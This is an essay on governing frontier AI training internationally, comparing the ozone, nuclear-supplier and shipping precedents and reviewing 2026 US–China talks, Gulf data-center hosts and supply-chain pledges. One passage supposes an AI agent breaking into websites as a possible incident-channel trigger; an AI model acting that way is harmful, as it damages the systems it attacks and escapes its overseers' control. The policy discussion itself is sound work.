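In the 1980s a few companies, mostly in North America, Western Europe and Japan, made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The American firm DuPont made about a quarter. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol to cut production. It could take effect once at least 11 countries, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so it needed the large users but not every country. Members stopped trading the chemicals with outsiders, which gave small countries a reason to join, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay to comply. The protocol now has 198 parties, and the world has phased out about 99% of the listed chemicals.

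Members of the Montreal Protocol also caught a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within about a year, after the Chinese authorities acted. AI agreements would lack two of the protocol's advantages. Scientists could detect the banned gas in the air, but a badly supervised training run leaves no trace that outsiders can measure. Ozone damage also depends on total emissions, so the world had time to find the breach and repair most of the harm.

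For uranium enrichment, the small group was the suppliers. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on export rules. The group had grown to 15 when it published its guidelines in 1978, and it now has 48 members and is called the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its rules slowed the spread of enrichment technology but did not stop it. In the mid-1970s the metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs to Pakistan from a poorly guarded subcontractor in the Netherlands, a member state. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, which undid much of what the other members' caution had achieved.

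The group shows that two hostile powers can cooperate to restrict third countries. It did not restrain the powers themselves, whose nuclear arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. An AI agreement built only on chip licenses would also leave the two leading powers unrestrained.

In shipping, countries competed to offer lax rules. A ship follows the law of the country whose flag it flies, and some countries register foreign owners' ships for a fee, attracting them with low taxes and few demands. The International Transport Workers' Federation counts more than 40 of these "flags of convenience". Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register over 40% of the world's shipping by carrying capacity. In 1967 and 1978 two Liberian-flagged tankers, the *Torrey Canyon* and the *Amoco Cadiz*, ran aground and spilled huge amounts of oil onto the coasts of England and France.

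Port countries eventually limited the damage. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports, detain unsafe ones and publish each flag's record. Several of the largest registries improved because shipowners wanted to avoid delays, though some of the worst ships moved to smaller registries. The EU's AI Act resembles port inspection because it applies when a company brings a model to the European market. That is too late to prevent harm a model does during training.

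| Precedent | Countries at the start | Countries now | Outcome | Did it restrain the strongest countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone chemicals | 24 and the European Economic Community | 198 parties, including the European Union | About 99% of the chemicals gone | Yes, they were the main producers |
| Uranium enrichment | 7 | 48 | Slower spread, with serious leaks | No |
| Ship registries | A few | More than 40 | Falling standards, then partial repair through port inspections | Only through inspections in port |

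The Gulf hosts are more like the nuclear suppliers' customers, who accept conditions to get the technology, than like the ship registries. They do resemble the registries in what they sell, offering foreign companies land, cheap energy, quick decisions and sometimes a choice of law, as in Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law. But a country can open a ship registry with little more than an office, while a Gulf site needs a large supply of American chips.

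The Emirates made a bargain of that kind in a 2009 agreement with the United States, promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on their territory in return for access to American nuclear technology. They can ask for new terms if a neighbour gets a better deal. An AI license could likewise be conditional on safety commitments, though the Emirates would probably want Saudi Arabia to face the same terms.

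Competition does not have to lower standards. Chiara Spina of the business school Insead told The National that the Emirates' advantage would lie in data centers that "proved to be extremely safe". She was talking about American scrutiny of how buyers use chips rather than the safety of training. Customers would pay for safe training only if they could tell which hosts provide it. The American exemptions of July 2026 carry no conditions about the safety of training, and without them the Gulf hosts could come to resemble the lax registries.

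### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to launch a government dialogue on AI. Bessent said then that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24. The two governments announced the details on September 25 and 26, after Xi's visit to Washington. They would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the US text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

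VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the incident channel was not yet working in mid-November and that officials relied on direct contact between senior people. The channel's value will depend on what the two sides agree to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Medicare breach would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

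Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise the channel could carry only what companies chose to disclose. Australia, for example, waited 83 days for OpenAI's email.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Nine days earlier, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA notes that no written statement from the summit contains this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.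 China's account mentions greater cooperation on AI. Nothing the two governments have announced limits a training run or lets either side inspect the other's sites.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted remote access to American chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi he expected no problems as long as both held power, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, but Trump has two years left in office. They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

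The main new commitment within the United States is the White House accord of September 29, which Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Forbes and other outlets reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so if an American developer is the weakest link, it can drop these checks.

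The November pledge, the San Francisco Declaration, concerns a different danger. The United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the Emirates signed it on November 15. All ten take part in Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure technology supply chains, begun in December 2025. They agreed on which technologies and infrastructure need protection, and promised to cooperate against theft and smuggling. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the text, lists five proposed working groups, one of them on the security and resilience of AI. Officials discussed what the groups could deliver in six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

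Better protection against theft would help, since theft comes close to a pure weakest-link problem. But of the five countries where Epoch AI has located a large working site, only the United States signed the supply-chain agreement. China, Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal did not, and neither did Taiwan, which fabricates the chips. The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to follow, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Their signatures would strengthen control over chipmaking machines but would not add another country where Epoch AI has located a frontier site.

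Five days after the pledge, Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad. This works against the pledge, because several signatories, including the Emirates, want that investment. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) points out that Congress holds the power to tax and that Trump did not say which authority he would use. Data centers also face local resistance in the United States, where voters had favoured limits on them in 53 of the 54 relevant local ballot measures decided by November 20. A tax that kept training runs in the United States would also leave only the US government able to stop them.

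### Objections to a small club

The most common objection is that these agreements would lack legitimacy. A badly supervised training run could harm people everywhere, but most of them live in countries that would have no seat in a US–China agreement or a compact of hosts. Blomquist and colleagues warn that the gap between countries that develop frontier AI and those that only use it can restrict cooperation on safety to "a few key decision-makers", and they worry that safety rules could hold back poorer countries' use of AI for development. China makes a similar complaint about Pax Silica. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said on November 16 that Beijing opposes closed and exclusive groupings in AI, though a US–China agreement would also exclude nearly all countries.

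Supporters of a small club can reply that training runs would continue while 190 governments negotiate. The ozone protocol started with 24 countries and became universal. A club can also choose its members by a published rule instead of by alliance, for example by admitting any country with a working site above 170,000 H100e. Malaysia would already qualify, and Israel would have to wait until it had such a site. Countries without a seat could still receive incident reports and safety methods, and Australia would gain more from a guaranteed warning within days than from a vote in a large assembly.

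A harder objection is that the club would give the strongest countries even more power. Members could use safety as a reason to deny chips to competitors and keep their lead. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, recognised five nuclear-armed states and committed them to negotiate disarmament, and many other members complain that the five never seriously did. Blomquist and colleagues also note that great powers might provide safety by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests and preserve their technological advantages.

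The United States already has most of the world's AI compute, with or without an agreement, and an agreement could impose duties on it that it doesn't have now. Whether it would do so depends on the terms. The remote-access rule doesn't cover how carefully customers train, which shows the risk that an agreement would leave out such duties too. A club could lower this risk by applying the same safety tests to its own members, publishing its decisions, and letting the agreement expire unless members renew it.

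Critics also ask who would supervise the club. Members that share alliances or investments may overlook each other's lapses, as the nuclear suppliers did not restrict their own arsenals. The rivalry between Washington and Beijing might help here, because each would have a strong motive to find the other's failures. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, for up to 13 years. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

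Missiles are easier to inspect than training runs. An inspector at a factory gate could measure the missiles that came out without learning how they worked, but an inspector who checks how a developer monitors a model may learn things worth stealing. The two governments could start with matters that reveal less, such as the size and location of large sites, incident reports and rehearsed shutdowns. Neither could order a shutdown on the other's territory, so each would still have to trust its own officials to act on what they found.
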